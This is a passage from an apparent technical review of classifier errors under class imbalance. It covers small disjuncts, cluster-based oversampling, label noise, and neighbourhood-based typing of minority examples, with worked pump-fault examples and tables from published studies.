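|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 30 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 60 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The area under the curve is 0.030 + 0.225 + 0.570 = 0.825. The area on each side of the diagonal is 0.5, so the error concentration is (0.825 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.65.

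The area under this curve can be read like an AUC, as the probability that a randomly chosen error comes from a smaller disjunct than a randomly chosen correct example, with ties counting half. In the example, it is 82.5%. Like an AUC, error concentration does not depend on the number of errors.

Weiss's main illustration is Vote, a data set of 435 examples. An unpruned C4.5 tree had an error rate of 6.9% and about 50 disjuncts, 45 of them with a size below 10. In an average test set of about 43 examples, those 45 disjuncts classified 7.1 correctly and 2.4 wrongly, an error rate of 25%, compared with about 2% in the larger disjuncts. Three quarters of the errors in the 45 small disjuncts came from disjuncts of size 0 or 1. The error concentration was 0.848. *Small Disjuncts*, a research summary, reports that in the same data, the smallest disjuncts that together cover 20% of the correct test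 examples account for more than 90% of the errors.

### Thirty data sets

Earlier studies had examined only one or two data sets each. Weiss measured error concentration on thirty, using C4.5 and Ripper, a program that learns sets of rules. The average was 0.471 for C4.5 and 0.445 for Ripper, so an error came from a smaller disjunct than a correctly classified example about 74% of the time for C4.5 and 72% for Ripper. The same ten data sets had the highest error concentration for both programs, which suggests that the measure depends on the data as well as the learner.

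The values varied widely across data sets. The next table gives results for six data sets with unpruned C4.5. "Small disjuncts" here means the smallest disjuncts that together hold 10% of the correctly classified test examples. The last two columns are calculated from Weiss's figures.

| Data set | Minority share | Error rate | Error concentration | Errors in small disjuncts | Error rate, small disjuncts | Error rate, other disjuncts |
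|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 47.8% | 0.3% | 0.874 | 75.0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Breast-wisc (tumours) | 34.5% | 5.0% | 0.662 | 47.3% | 20% | 3% |
| Crx (credit applications) | 44.5% | 19.0% | 0.502 | 32.4% | 43% | 15% |
| Adult (incomes) | 23.9% | 16.3% | 0.424 | 28.7% | 36% | 13% |
| German (credit risk) | 30.0% | 31.7% | 0.356 | 17.8% | 45% | 30% |
| Blackjack (card game) | 35.6% | 27.8% | 0.108 | 18.6% | 42% | 26% |

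Errors were most concentrated in small disjuncts on Kr-vs-kp, where the classes are almost equal in size, so this concentration does not require class imbalance. However, the tree made only about ten errors on the dataset's 3,196 examples, and even its small disjuncts were right 98% of the time. On German, small disjuncts had a far higher error rate than on Kr-vs-kp but accounted for less than a fifth of the errors, because the rest of the tree did badly too.

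The same pattern held across all thirty data sets, with error concentration above 0.5 whenever the error rate was below 12%. Weiss suggests that easily learned concepts contain very general cases, which produce large and accurate disjuncts, so most of the errors occur in the small ones. When Weiss increased the training data from 10% of each data set to 90%, C4.5's average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4%, and error concentration also rose in 27 of the 30 data sets, from an average of 0.347 to 0.471. The extra examples made the large disjuncts more accurate and let the trees form new small ones, some probably for rare cases that the smaller samples had missed.

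Weiss also estimated how much repairing the small disjuncts would reduce the error rate. If the smallest disjuncts covering 10% of the training examples had the same error rate as all the others, C4.5's average error rate would fall from 18.4% to 15.2%. If the same were true of the smallest disjuncts covering 20% of the examples, it would fall to 13.5%. Even a perfect repair of this kind would therefore remove only about a sixth of the errors in the first case and a quarter in the second, and Weiss does not suppose that any real method could achieve it.

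Pruning achieved much less, lowering the average error rate to 17.5% for C4.5 and from 19.0% to 16.9% for Ripper. It also spread the errors more evenly, cutting the average error concentration to 0.375 and 0.206 respectively. This is a disadvantage for users who can act on only the most reliable predictions, such as a company that can afford to send letters to only some customers. When Weiss used only the largest disjuncts, covering up to 30% of the training examples, pruned C4.5 trees had an error rate of 12.5%, against 9.7% for unpruned ones.

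These figures count errors on every class together, and most of the data sets are only mildly skewed. They show that small disjuncts are error-prone in general, but not how many of a minority class's errors come from its small subconcepts. An experimenter has to know where the subconcepts are to measure that.

### Does imbalance do its harm by creating small disjuncts?

Jo and Japkowicz argued in *Class Imbalances versus Small Disjuncts* (2004) that imbalance does its harm through small disjuncts and not directly.

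Their argument depends on how well the classifier does when the classes stay unequal but every minority subconcept has plenty of examples. If it does well, the small subconcepts caused the earlier failure. In the nearest-neighbour calculation for 32 pieces, going from one minority example per piece to ten cut the misses from 40% to 8%, even though the imbalance ratio rose. Balancing the classes as well cut them only to 4%. For that classifier, most of the harm comes from having too few examples in each subconcept.

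Whether imbalance creates small disjuncts depends on how the data become imbalanced. If the total number of examples is fixed, more skew means fewer minority examples in every subconcept, so the disjuncts that cover them must shrink. Adding majority examples while the minority stays the same does not shrink the subconcepts. For example, a separate cluster of eight leaking seals can have a leaf of size eight whether there are 2,000 working pumps or 200,000.

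When the classes overlap, however, imbalance can itself create smaller disjuncts, and these do not correspond to any subconcept. Suppose the two classes are thoroughly mixed along one feature, and an unpruned tree splits wherever the class changes from one training example to the next. The average minority leaf then covers 2 examples at 1:1, 1.25 at 4:1 and 1.06 at 16:1, because the additional majority examples separate the minority ones.

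Even if Jo and Japkowicz are right that imbalance produces small disjuncts, which then cause errors, imbalance still causes those errors indirectly. Their argument would count against imbalance as a cause only if small disjuncts usually had another cause, as they evidently do in the nearly balanced Kr-vs-kp data.

The argument still matters in practice because it implies which remedies will work. An engineer with records of 2,000 pumps, 40 of them faulty, could discard the records of all but 40 working pumps, which makes the ratio 1:1 but leaves only eight leaking seals. The engineer could instead collect records of 20,000 pumps, which keeps the ratio at 49:1 but provides about 80 leaking seals. If imbalance does harm only by making subconcepts small, only the second option should help.

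There is some evidence that small subgroups are not the only way imbalance causes errors. When Japkowicz discarded majority examples, the neural networks generally improved, even though every minority subconcept stayed the same size. Subconcept size therefore can't explain all of the effect of imbalance on those networks.

### Balancing the subconcepts as well as the classes

Ordinary oversampling copies minority examples at random until the classes are equal. This leaves a large subconcept as dominant within its class as before. Jo and Japkowicz's method, cluster-based oversampling, tries to equalise the subconcepts too:

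1. A clustering program divides each class into groups of similar examples.
2. Random copying enlarges every majority cluster to the size of the largest one.
3. Random copying then enlarges the minority clusters to equal sizes, so that together they match the new total for the majority.

In the pump example, suppose that the 1,960 working pumps form a cluster of 1,800 ordinary pumps and a cluster of 160 that the operators run hard. Leaving out the two mislabelled pumps, the methods would give these training sets:

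| Group | Original | Ordinary oversampling | Cluster-based oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, ordinary | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Working, run hard | 160 | 160 | 1,800 |
| Worn bearings | 30 | 1,547 | 1,800 |
| Leaking seals | 8 | 413 | 1,800 |

Each leaking seal now appears 225 times, and each worn bearing 60 times. In C4.5, copying could keep pruning from removing a subconcept of four examples, because the program treats the copies as independent evidence. But it would not change a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses one neighbour, since every copy lies exactly where the original does. Copying also gives no learner any more information about the subconcept's true extent.

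The method also depends on finding the right clusters. If the clustering program put the two mislabelled pumps in their own cluster, there would be three minority clusters of 1,200 examples each, and each wrong label would appear 600 times.

Weiss reports that Jo and Japkowicz showed cluster-based oversampling can improve classifiers trained on imbalanced data, and takes this as evidence that understanding small disjuncts better can lead to better classification methods. The improvement alone is weak evidence that small disjuncts cause the errors, because the method changes the class ratio, the relative sizes of the subconcepts and the effective decision threshold all at once. A better test is to compare it with ordinary oversampling, which also brings the classes to 1:1. If the cluster-based version does better, particularly on the small subconcepts, then balancing the subconcepts must have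 contributed.

In *Learning with Class Skews and Small Disjuncts*, Prati, Batista and Monard (2004) investigated the same link with two other methods. Both create minority examples with SMOTE and then clean the data. One cleans with Tomek links, which are pairs of examples from opposite classes that are each other's nearest neighbours. The other uses the edited nearest neighbour rule, which removes examples whose neighbours mostly belong to another class. They concluded that both methods were effective against class imbalance and might, in some cases, help to remove undesirable disjuncts. However, simple random oversampling sometimes gave comparable results with less computing. Random oversampling does not adjust for subconcepts, so its success in those cases suggests that their relative sizes were not the main problem.

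### Do small disjuncts err because they predict the minority?

In Jo and Japkowicz's account, imbalance leads to small disjuncts, which cause errors. Weiss and Provost's data partly fit this account, since leaves that predicted the minority class were smaller on average than those that predicted the majority. They concluded that minority predictions are wrong more often partly because they come from smaller disjuncts.

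Weiss, in *Research on Small Disjuncts*, argues that the influence also runs in the other direction, and that small disjuncts have high error rates partly because they tend to predict the minority class. A prediction of the rarer class is more likely to be wrong regardless of the disjunct's size. If there are nine majority examples for every minority example and someone labels the leaves of a tree at random, the leaves labelled "minority" will be wrong 90% of the time and those labelled "majority" 10% of the time. If small leaves more often have the minority label, they will have a higher error rate even if size makes no difference.

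For instance, suppose minority predictions are wrong 30% of the time and majority predictions 5% of the time, whatever the size of the leaf. If 60% of test examples in small leaves receive a minority prediction, compared with 10% in large leaves, the error rates will be 20% in small leaves and 7.5% in large ones.

To estimate how much this matters, Weiss trained C4.5 on two versions of each of the 26 data sets from the study with Provost, one with the natural class frequencies and one with balanced classes. Both versions had the same number of training examples. The average error concentration fell from 0.496 with natural frequencies to 0.396 with balanced classes, or 20%. On the 18 data sets with a minority share of at most 30%, it fell from 0.537 to 0.387, or 28%. Weiss concluded that class imbalance is partly responsible for the high error rate of small disjuncts.

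About four fifths of the concentration of errors in small disjuncts remained after balancing, so the tendency to predict the minority class is not the main reason why small disjuncts err. The reduction that did occur may not be due entirely to that tendency, because Weiss kept the total number of training examples fixed, so balancing also added minority examples. For Letter-a, at the training-set size that Weiss and Provost used, the minority would rise from about 23 examples to about 295. Each minority subconcept would then have many more examples, which could also make the small disjuncts more accurate.

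A better test would compare small and large leaves that predict the same class. If small minority leaves are wrong more often than large minority leaves, the predicted class cannot explain the difference, but overlap still might. In the earlier example of two thoroughly mixed classes at 4:1, the minority leaves of an unpruned tree cover 1.25 training examples on average and are wrong 80% of the time, while the majority leaves cover 5 and are wrong 20% of the time. At 1:1, leaves of both kinds cover 2 examples on average and are wrong half the time. Such a tree has many error-prone small disjuncts even though neither class contains a subgroup that more data could help it learn.

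## Does mislabelled data do more harm than imbalance?

Suppose someone flips 1% of the labels at random in a data set of 10,000 examples. If 5,000 examples are positive, about 50 positives are mislabelled as negative and 50 negatives as positive, so 1% of the positive labels are wrong. If only 100 are positive, about one positive is mislabelled as negative and 99 of the 9,900 negatives as positive. That leaves 99 correct positive labels and 99 wrong ones, an error rate of 50%. *A comparative study on noise filtering of imbalanced data sets* (Szeghalmy and Fazekas, 2024) gives a milder example with 500 majority and 50 minority examples, where a 2% error rate makes about 17% of the minority labels wrong.

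The noise is less harmful than it looks from these figures. The 99 mislabelled negatives are scattered among 9,801 correctly labelled ones, so a learner that pools nearby examples can correct for them. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies every wrong label, gets about 99% of each class right if the classes are well separated, whether there are 5,000 positives or 100. Its F1-score still falls from 0.99 with 5,000 positives to 0.66 with 100 if the test set has the same class frequencies as the training set, because misclassifying 1% of 9,900 negatives produces about as many false positives as there are true positives.

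### How labels go wrong

The damage also depends on which examples get the wrong labels. *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters* (2021) reports that the choice of noise model can change experimental results when the classes are imbalanced. In the pump example, the noise is uniform if a technician occasionally ticks the wrong box, because working and faulty pumps are mislabelled at the same rate. It is class-dependent if the office sometimes loses a fault report, because some faulty pumps keep the label "working" but no working pump is labelled "faulty". It is feature-dependent if nobody on the staff can recognise a leaking seal, because all eight pumps with leaking seals then have the wrong label and all thirty with worn bearings have the right one.

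Class-dependent noise has a simple theory. Let α be the probability that a true positive loses its label, β the probability that a true negative gains one, and η(*x*) the true probability that an example at *x* is positive. The probability that the example has a positive label is then

(1 − α)η(*x*) + β[1 − η(*x*)] = β + (1 − α − β)η(*x*).

As long as α + β is below 1, the noisy probability rises whenever η(*x*) rises, so a classifier that learned the noisy probabilities exactly would still rank examples in the right order. But its threshold may be wrong, because a noisy probability of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of (0.5 − β)/(1 − α − β). With uniform noise (α = β), the true probability is also 0.5. If 40% of the positives are mislabelled as negative and no negatives are mislabelled, it is 0.83.

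When the two Gaussian classes are equal in size, that shift cuts recall from 84% to 58% at *d* = 2 but only from 99.9% to 99.7% at *d* = 6. Once half of the positives are labelled negative, the probability of a positive label in the noisy data never exceeds 0.5, so the classifier stops predicting positives however far apart the classes are.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved related results for AUC and for balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy). If a share *a* of the positive labels and a share *b* of the negative labels are wrong, then

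AUC on noisy labels = (1 − *a* − *b*) × AUC on true labels + (*a* + *b*)/2.

Balanced error follows the same formula. So if *a* + *b* is below 1, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the true ones. Finding it doesn't require knowing the noise rates.

Label noise in a test set can also be mistaken for harm from imbalance. If 1% of labels are flipped at a class ratio of 99:1, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is almost zero, so the formula gives a perfect classifier an AUC of only 0.75 on the noisy labels. With balanced classes and the same noise rate, its AUC is 0.99.

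The theory assumes that noise rates are the same throughout a class, and does not cover errors caused by having few training examples. The leaking seals violate the assumption of equal noise rates. They are 8 of the 38 truly faulty pumps, so α averages 21% but is 100% in the lower-left cluster. Any learner would rank those pumps as working, and more records with the same errors would not help. Real errors may often be of this kind. In bug prediction, researchers found a more realistic kind of label error far more challenging than artificial random noise.

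### Experiments on software data

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one group at Florida Atlantic University. Van Hulse and Khoshgoftaar (2009), in *Knowledge discovery from imbalanced and noisy data*, studied label noise and imbalance together. Van Hulse, Khoshgoftaar and Napolitano (2011) then trained over a million models with 11 learning methods, varying the size of the data set, the class frequencies, the amount of noise and the class it fell in. They concluded that all these factors play a critical role, which doesn't establish whether noise does more harm than imbalance.

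Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data*, looked more closely at where the noise falls. They used seven sets of measurements on NASA software modules, where the minority class is "fault-prone". To start from nearly clean data, they first removed examples that looked mislabelled, which left 302 to 2,445 modules per set, 6% to 20% of them fault-prone. They then flipped training labels and left the test labels alone. The number of flips was

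2 × noise level × number of positives,

with noise levels from 10% to 50%. For 100 positives and 900 negatives, a level of 30% means 60 flips, or 6% of all labels. Between 0% and 100% of the flips came from the minority class. Folleco and colleagues also corrupted the features to varying degrees, and trained more than 5.5 million models with 11 learners.

The table shows average results for six of the learners, with all flips in one class or the other.

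| Learner | AUC, majority flips | AUC, minority flips | F1, majority flips | F1, minority flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.881 | 0.544 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.970 | 0.968 | 0.850 | 0.494 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.669 |
| C4.5, unpruned | 0.966 | 0.914 | 0.855 | 0.534 |
| C4.5, pruned | 0.944 | 0.801 | 0.895 | 0.512 |
| Support vector machine | 0.989 | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.423 |

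Minority flips did more harm to all six, even though their columns leave out the 50% noise level, which would have relabelled every positive. But random forests and nearest neighbours kept almost all of their AUC while their F1-scores fell sharply. The theory predicts this pattern, since losing positive labels preserves the order of the examples and makes a threshold of 0.5 too high. Folleco and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for F1, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the loss. Pruned C4.5 trees lost far more AUC than unpruned ones, probably because pruning merges leaves whose examples now mostly have the majority label, so the tree can no longer rank those examples against each other.

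Folleco and colleagues concluded that performance depended most on the share of label flips in the minority class, ahead of the noise level. They used an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain. The statistics behind their conclusion measure how much the 11 learners differ in their response to each factor, not how far performance falls. With so many models, nearly every effect was also significant at the 0.0001 level.

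Averaged over all 11 learners, the effects of the location and the amount of noise are much closer in size, and about equal over the ranges tested. As the minority's share of the flips rises from 0% to 75%, mean AUC falls from 0.967 to 0.887 and mean F1 from 0.857 to 0.579. As the noise level rises from 10% to 40%, AUC falls from 0.964 to 0.895 and F1 from 0.855 to 0.576, although these figures include an equal level of feature noise.

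### Why the same number of flips hurts the minority more

A wrong label harms the classification of examples near it, so the table gives the share of wrong labels in the region of the affected class. The figures are for classes that don't overlap and a minority class of 100 examples.

| Class ratio | 40 flips in minority | 40 flips in majority | 80 flips in minority | 80 flips in majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
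| 1:1 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 9:1 | 40% | 4.4% | 80% | 8.9% |
| 99:1 | 40% | 0.4% | 80% | 0.8% |

This arithmetic fits the results of an experiment on twelve bioinformatics data sets with varying degrees of imbalance. The researchers chose clean data that were relatively easy to learn from, and varied both the number of wrong labels and the class they fell in. When the number of wrong labels was at most 40% of the size of the minority class, the data remained nearly as easy to learn from, whichever class had the noise. Above that level, noise in the minority class did little more harm than noise in the majority class if the original data were mostly balanced, but much more if they were highly imbalanced.

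With 40 flips, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones everywhere, so a learner that averages over enough neighbours predicts correctly. With 80 flips in the minority, correct labels no longer outnumber wrong ones everywhere. The limit of 40% probably applies only to easy data, because in the Gaussian example with *d* = 2, losing 40% of the positive labels reduced recall by 26 percentage points.

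Dubel, Wijata and Nalepa (2023), in *On the Impact of Noisy Labels on Supervised Classification Models*, flipped the same percentage of labels in each class instead of the same number. This gives the two regions equal shares of wrong labels, so noise in either class should have similar effects. They tested eight learners on artificial data and almost 40 benchmark data sets, and measured the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and true labels. The effects were similar, except that minority noise visibly lowered the coefficient when the class ratio exceeded about 1.8:1. No benchmark had a ratio above 1.88:1, so the evidence for this exception comes from a very narrow range of ratios.

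Label noise in the majority class can even help. Labelling some negatives as positive lowers the effective threshold, which raises recall. *Learning imbalanced data with beneficial label noise* proposes deliberately adding wrong labels to treat imbalance.

### What lies behind the claim that noise matters more

Folleco and colleagues did not vary the class frequencies, so their experiment cannot compare noise with imbalance. The common claim that classifiers are more sensitive to noise than to imbalance comes from experiments by Seiffert, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues. Increasing the imbalance changed the AUC of most learners only slightly, while noise had a larger effect. They also found that imbalance mattered more as it became more severe, which the common claim omits.

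Using AUC favours this result because AUC doesn't measure harm from an unsuitable threshold. There is also no common scale for comparing a noise level of 30% with a class ratio of 9:1. Studies even define noise levels differently. For two-class data, "10% noise" means that 10% of the labels are flipped in one of Weiss's experiments, but about 5% in another, where the random replacement may be the original label. In the data of Folleco and colleagues, it means about 2.5% on average.

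Flipping labels also changes the apparent class ratio. In an example from Folleco and colleagues, 45 of 100 positives and 15 of 900 negatives swap labels. The training set then has 70 positive and 930 negative labels, so the ratio rises from 9:1 to about 13:1. Some of the harm attributed to noise could therefore come from the loss of minority examples.

An experimenter could separate the effects of wrong labels and imbalance by comparing mislabelling some minority examples with deleting them. Suppose two classes on a line don't overlap, and there are 100 minority and 900 majority examples. Deleting 40 minority examples raises the share of the minority class that a nearest-neighbour classifier misses from 0.4% to 0.8%. Mislabelling them instead raises it to about 40%, or about 15% if the classifier takes a vote among 25 neighbours. For these classifiers, wrong labels are much worse than missing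 examples, at least when the noise is in the minority class.

The comparison is different for uniform noise. In the earlier example with 100 features, the classifier scored new cases by their position along the line between the two class averages. The next table shows the same example with 1% of the labels flipped at random.

| Minority examples | Majority examples | AUC, clean labels | AUC, 1% flipped |
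|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.897 | 0.875 |

The flipped labels do no visible harm when the classes are balanced, but at 99:1 they lower AUC by about as much as the move from 1:1 to 99:1 did. At that ratio, half of the positive labels are wrong, so the average of the examples labelled positive lies halfway between the true class means. This halves the difference that the classifier has to detect. About twice as many examples are labelled positive, which only partly compensates, so the net effect is roughly the same as discarding half of the minority examples.

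The loss nearly disappears if the training set is a hundred times larger at the same class ratio and noise rate. So uniform noise seriously harms this classifier only when there are few minority examples. Napolitano (2009), in *Classification techniques for noisy and imbalanced data*, also reports that performance falls further when noise and imbalance occur together. There is then no single answer to which does more harm, as with overlap and imbalance.

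### False small disjuncts and true ones

In decision trees, much of the harm from wrong labels comes from the small disjuncts they create. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, trained C4.5 on 200 examples from each of two real data sets, one of chess endgames and one of breast tumours. Neither was strongly imbalanced. In the chess data, flipping 10% of the labels tripled the share of examples that fell in disjuncts of size 100 or less. Low levels of noise also raised the smallest disjuncts' share of the errors. At 30% noise, the large disjuncts performed badly too, and errors were no longer concentrated in the small ones.

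Weiss later added noise to 27 data sets. The number of leaves in unpruned trees rose steeply with the noise level, and pruning removed almost all of the increase. On Vote, 10% class noise raised the error rate of unpruned trees from 6.9% to 9.0%, while pruned trees stayed at 5.3%. Across the 27 data sets, however, noise raised the error rate of pruned trees somewhat. Weiss attributes at least part of this increase to the learner's inability to tell true exceptions from noise.

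C4.5's error estimates show how pruning can confuse a real small subconcept with label noise. If a single working pump is mislabelled "faulty", C4.5 correctly removes the leaf around it. If eight faulty pumps lie together among many working ones and all the labels are correct, C4.5 keeps the box around the eight, because it estimates 6.8 errors with the box and 10.7 without it. But if two of the eight, lying apart in the middle of the group, are mislabelled "working", the estimates become 9.0 errors with the box and 8.5 without it. C4.5 then prunes the box, and the tree classifies all eight faulty pumps as working. Turning off pruning would keep the box, but it would also keep the false disjuncts that wrong labels create.

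*Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts* (Weiss, 1995) gives some evidence that moderate mislabelling may do little harm. The experiments used artificial data built from 32 cases, each a combination of five yes-or-no features. Some cases were 16 times as common as others, but the two classes were equally frequent. With 1,000 training examples and no pruning, class noise mattered only at about 30% or more. In one domain, C4.5 misclassified 10% of the rarest cases at 30% noise and 36% at 40% noise. Noise in the features did much more harm. In another domain, randomly changing 5% of the feature values in both training and test data led to errors on 36% of the rarest cases, partly because corrupted common cases can look like rare ones and outnumber them.

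Class noise did so little because even the rarest cases appeared about ten times each in the training data. A tree learns the wrong class for a case only if most copies of that case are mislabelled. With ten copies, the chance of this is 0.1% at 10% noise, 10% at 30% and 27% at 40%, counting a tie as half. With only three copies, the chance at 10% noise is 2.8%, about thirty times as high as with ten. Weiss noted that a smaller training set might have made class noise harmful at lower levels.

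## Which factor matters most in real data sets?

In the experiments with artificial data, the researchers controlled the overlap, the wrong labels and the subconcepts. Nobody can do that with real data, and it is hard even to tell which factor is present. For example, an analyst who had only the pump records could not know that two of the 40 "faulty" pumps were mislabelled, because a pump labelled faulty can have five working pumps as its nearest neighbours whether or not its label is correct.

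If a pump labelled faulty has five working pumps as its nearest neighbours, the label may be wrong. The classes may also overlap. If 5% of pumps with similar readings are faulty, a faulty pump among them has five working neighbours 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Or the pump may have a rare fault that appears only once in the 2,000 records.

Ten times as many records would help to distinguish these explanations. About 54 new pumps would then fall in the area that holds this pump and its five neighbours. If the classes overlap there, about three of them would be faulty. If technicians mislabel one working pump in a thousand, probably none of the 54 would be labelled faulty. If one pump in 2,000 has the rare fault, the new records would include about nine more cases close to the first. The analyst should correct a wrong label, collect more examples of a rare fault, and look for better features if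 the classes overlap.

### Sorting minority examples by their neighbours

Napierala and Stefanowski proposed sorting minority examples by the classes of their nearest neighbours in *Identification of Different Types of Minority Class Examples in Imbalanced Data*. They developed the method and applied it to 26 real data sets in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers* (2015). The method counts how many of a minority example's five nearest neighbours also belong to the minority class. The table gives the four types and how often each count would occur if the two classes were completely mixed.

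| Minority neighbours | Type | Mixed, 1:1 | Mixed, 4:1 | Mixed, 9:1 | Mixed, 99:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | safe | 18.8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 or 3 | borderline | 62.5% | 25.6% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | rare or borderline | 15.6% | 41.0% | 32.8% | 4.8% |
| 0 | outlier | 3.1% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 95.1% |

An example with one minority neighbour counts as rare if that neighbour has no minority neighbours, except perhaps the example itself. Otherwise, the example counts as borderline.

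In all four calculated columns, the features carry no information about the class, so the classes overlap completely. Increasing the skew alone changes the minority class from mostly borderline examples to mostly outliers. A large number of outliers in a skewed data set may therefore result from ordinary overlap.

Outliers can also arise without overlap, noise or rare subconcepts. In Balance-scale, one of the 26 data sets, each example gives the weight and distance on both sides of a scale, with values from 1 to 5, and the minority class consists of the 49 combinations that balance. For example, a weight of 1 at distance 4 on the left balances a weight of 2 at distance 2 on the right, because weight times distance is 4 on both sides. Changing any one of these numbers by one tips the scale, so the seven closest examples all belong to the majority. The features determine the class exactly and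 every label is correct. Yet when Napierala and Stefanowski used a version of the method that counts closer neighbours more heavily, it labelled every minority example an outlier. None of the learners they tested correctly classified even 1% of the minority class.

They warn against treating minority outliers as noise, and cite medical research in which experts often judged that examples flagged by noise filters were valid. Changing the neighbourhood, by using up to 17 neighbours or the weighted version, made little difference on most data sets, usually shifting the shares of the four types by 5 to 10 percentage points.

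In most of the 26 data sets, few minority examples were safe, while most majority examples were. The next table shows the share of each type that PART, a rule-learning program, found in seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Minority share | Safe | Borderline | Rare | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 3.4% | 73% | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Car | 4.0% | 92% | 91% | 100% | 47% |
| Seismic-bumps | 6.6% | 27% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
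| Abalone | 8.0% | 74% | 28% | 12% | 10% |
| Transfusion | 23.8% | 86% | 65% | 21% | 2% |
| Haberman | 26.5% | 90% | 48% | 21% | 5% |
| Credit-g | 30.0% | 66% | 53% | 41% | 32% |

Recall usually falls sharply from safe examples to outliers. Within a type, recall has no obvious connection with the minority's share of the data. Napierala and Stefanowski concluded that the type of example matters more than the class ratio or the size of the data set. They point out that Nursery and Car, with minority shares of 2.5% and 4%, are easier to learn than Transfusion, with 24%.

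Their published figures allow a rough test of this across all 26 data sets. The recall of unpruned C4.5 trees has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of minority examples that are safe (from the weighted version), but only 0.33 with the minority's share of the data and 0.34 with the number of minority examples. With 26 data sets, the two smaller correlations could be due to chance.

The 0.90 is unsurprising, because an example is safe when its neighbours would classify it correctly. The share of safe examples is therefore close to the recall of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and one classifier's recall should predict another's. The share measures how hard the minority class is to learn but not why, and skew may be part of the reason. When Napierala and Stefanowski tested the method on artificial data with separate classes and 800 examples, raising the ratio from 5:1 to 9:1 lowered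 the safe share from 64% to 52%, although they kept the share of true outliers at 10%.

### Adding difficult examples to artificial data

Researchers in the same group also built artificial data with chosen amounts of each type. Napierała, Stefanowski and Wilk (2010), in *Learning from Imbalanced Data in Presence of Noisy and Borderline Examples*, placed 800 points on a plane, 100 of them from the minority class. The minority formed five rectangles, a clover with five petals or a "paw" of three ellipses. The researchers then moved up to 70% of the minority into border areas where the classes overlapped. The table gives the recall of unpruned C4.5 trees and of MODLEM, a program that learns rules.

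| Borderline share | C4.5, rectangles | C4.5, clover | C4.5, paw | MODLEM, rectangles | MODLEM, clover | MODLEM, paw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The class ratio stayed at 7:1 throughout, so the borderline examples caused the fall in recall. One result suggests that they would do less damage in balanced data. When Napierała and colleagues copied minority examples at random until the classes were equal in size, C4.5's recall on the rectangles with 70% borderline examples rose from 0 to 64%, with a specificity of about 79%. Copying adds no information, so the original data already contained enough to find most of the minority examples. C4.5 missed them because the classes were imbalanced as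 well as overlapping.

Difficult examples can also make a learner miss easy ones. In a second experiment, 30% of the minority training examples were safe, 50% were borderline and 20% lay alone or in pairs among the majority. C4.5 found only 32% of the safe test examples in the rectangles, 2% in the clover and 42% in the paw.

In the 2013 chapter *Overlapping, Rare Examples and Class Decomposition in Learning Classifiers from Imbalanced Data*, Stefanowski varied more factors with similar shapes. One experiment had 800 examples, with the minority class in three rectangles. As the share of minority examples that were borderline or isolated rose from 0 to 30%, the recall of decision trees fell from 96% to 56%. Missing all of these difficult examples would have lowered recall only to 67%, so the trees must also have missed more of the other minority examples. With six rectangles, recall fell from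 88% to 34%, when missing all the difficult examples would have lowered it only to 62%. Stefanowski concluded that borderline and isolated examples may do more harm than splitting the minority into more parts, but concedes that increases in the two factors are not strictly comparable.

The chapter's figures also help to separate the effect of the class ratio from that of the number of minority examples. The next table gives the recall of decision trees on clovers with different numbers of petals.

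| Petals | 150 minority, 450 majority (3:1) | 100 minority, 500 majority (5:1) | 100 minority, 300 majority (3:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

On the five-petal clover, the trees had too few minority examples, and a milder ratio did not help them. Recall falls from 75% to 35% between the first two columns, as the ratio goes from 3:1 to 5:1, but Stefanowski held the total at 600, so the minority also shrank from 150 examples to 100. In the last column the ratio is 3:1 again with 100 minority examples, and recall is no better overall than at 5:1.

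Wojciechowski and Wilk, in *Difficulty Factors and Preprocessing in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2017), varied the number of features, the class ratio and the mixture of the four types. They found that the mixture of types mattered most, and that it also interacted with the other factors by worsening their effects.

### Overlap scores that change with skew

Comparing factors across real data sets requires a measure of overlap. A common one is N1, which is calculated from a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the examples. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (Dapaah and Grabowski) describes N1 as the share of links that join examples of different classes. *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* (Dapaah, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) defines it as the share of examples with at least one such link. A simpler measure is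 the share of minority examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to the majority class.

All three depend on the class ratio. Suppose there is one feature, so the tree links each example to the next along the line, and the classes are completely mixed. If *p* is the minority's share, the expected values are 2*p*(1 − *p*), 3*p*(1 − *p*) and 1 − *p*.

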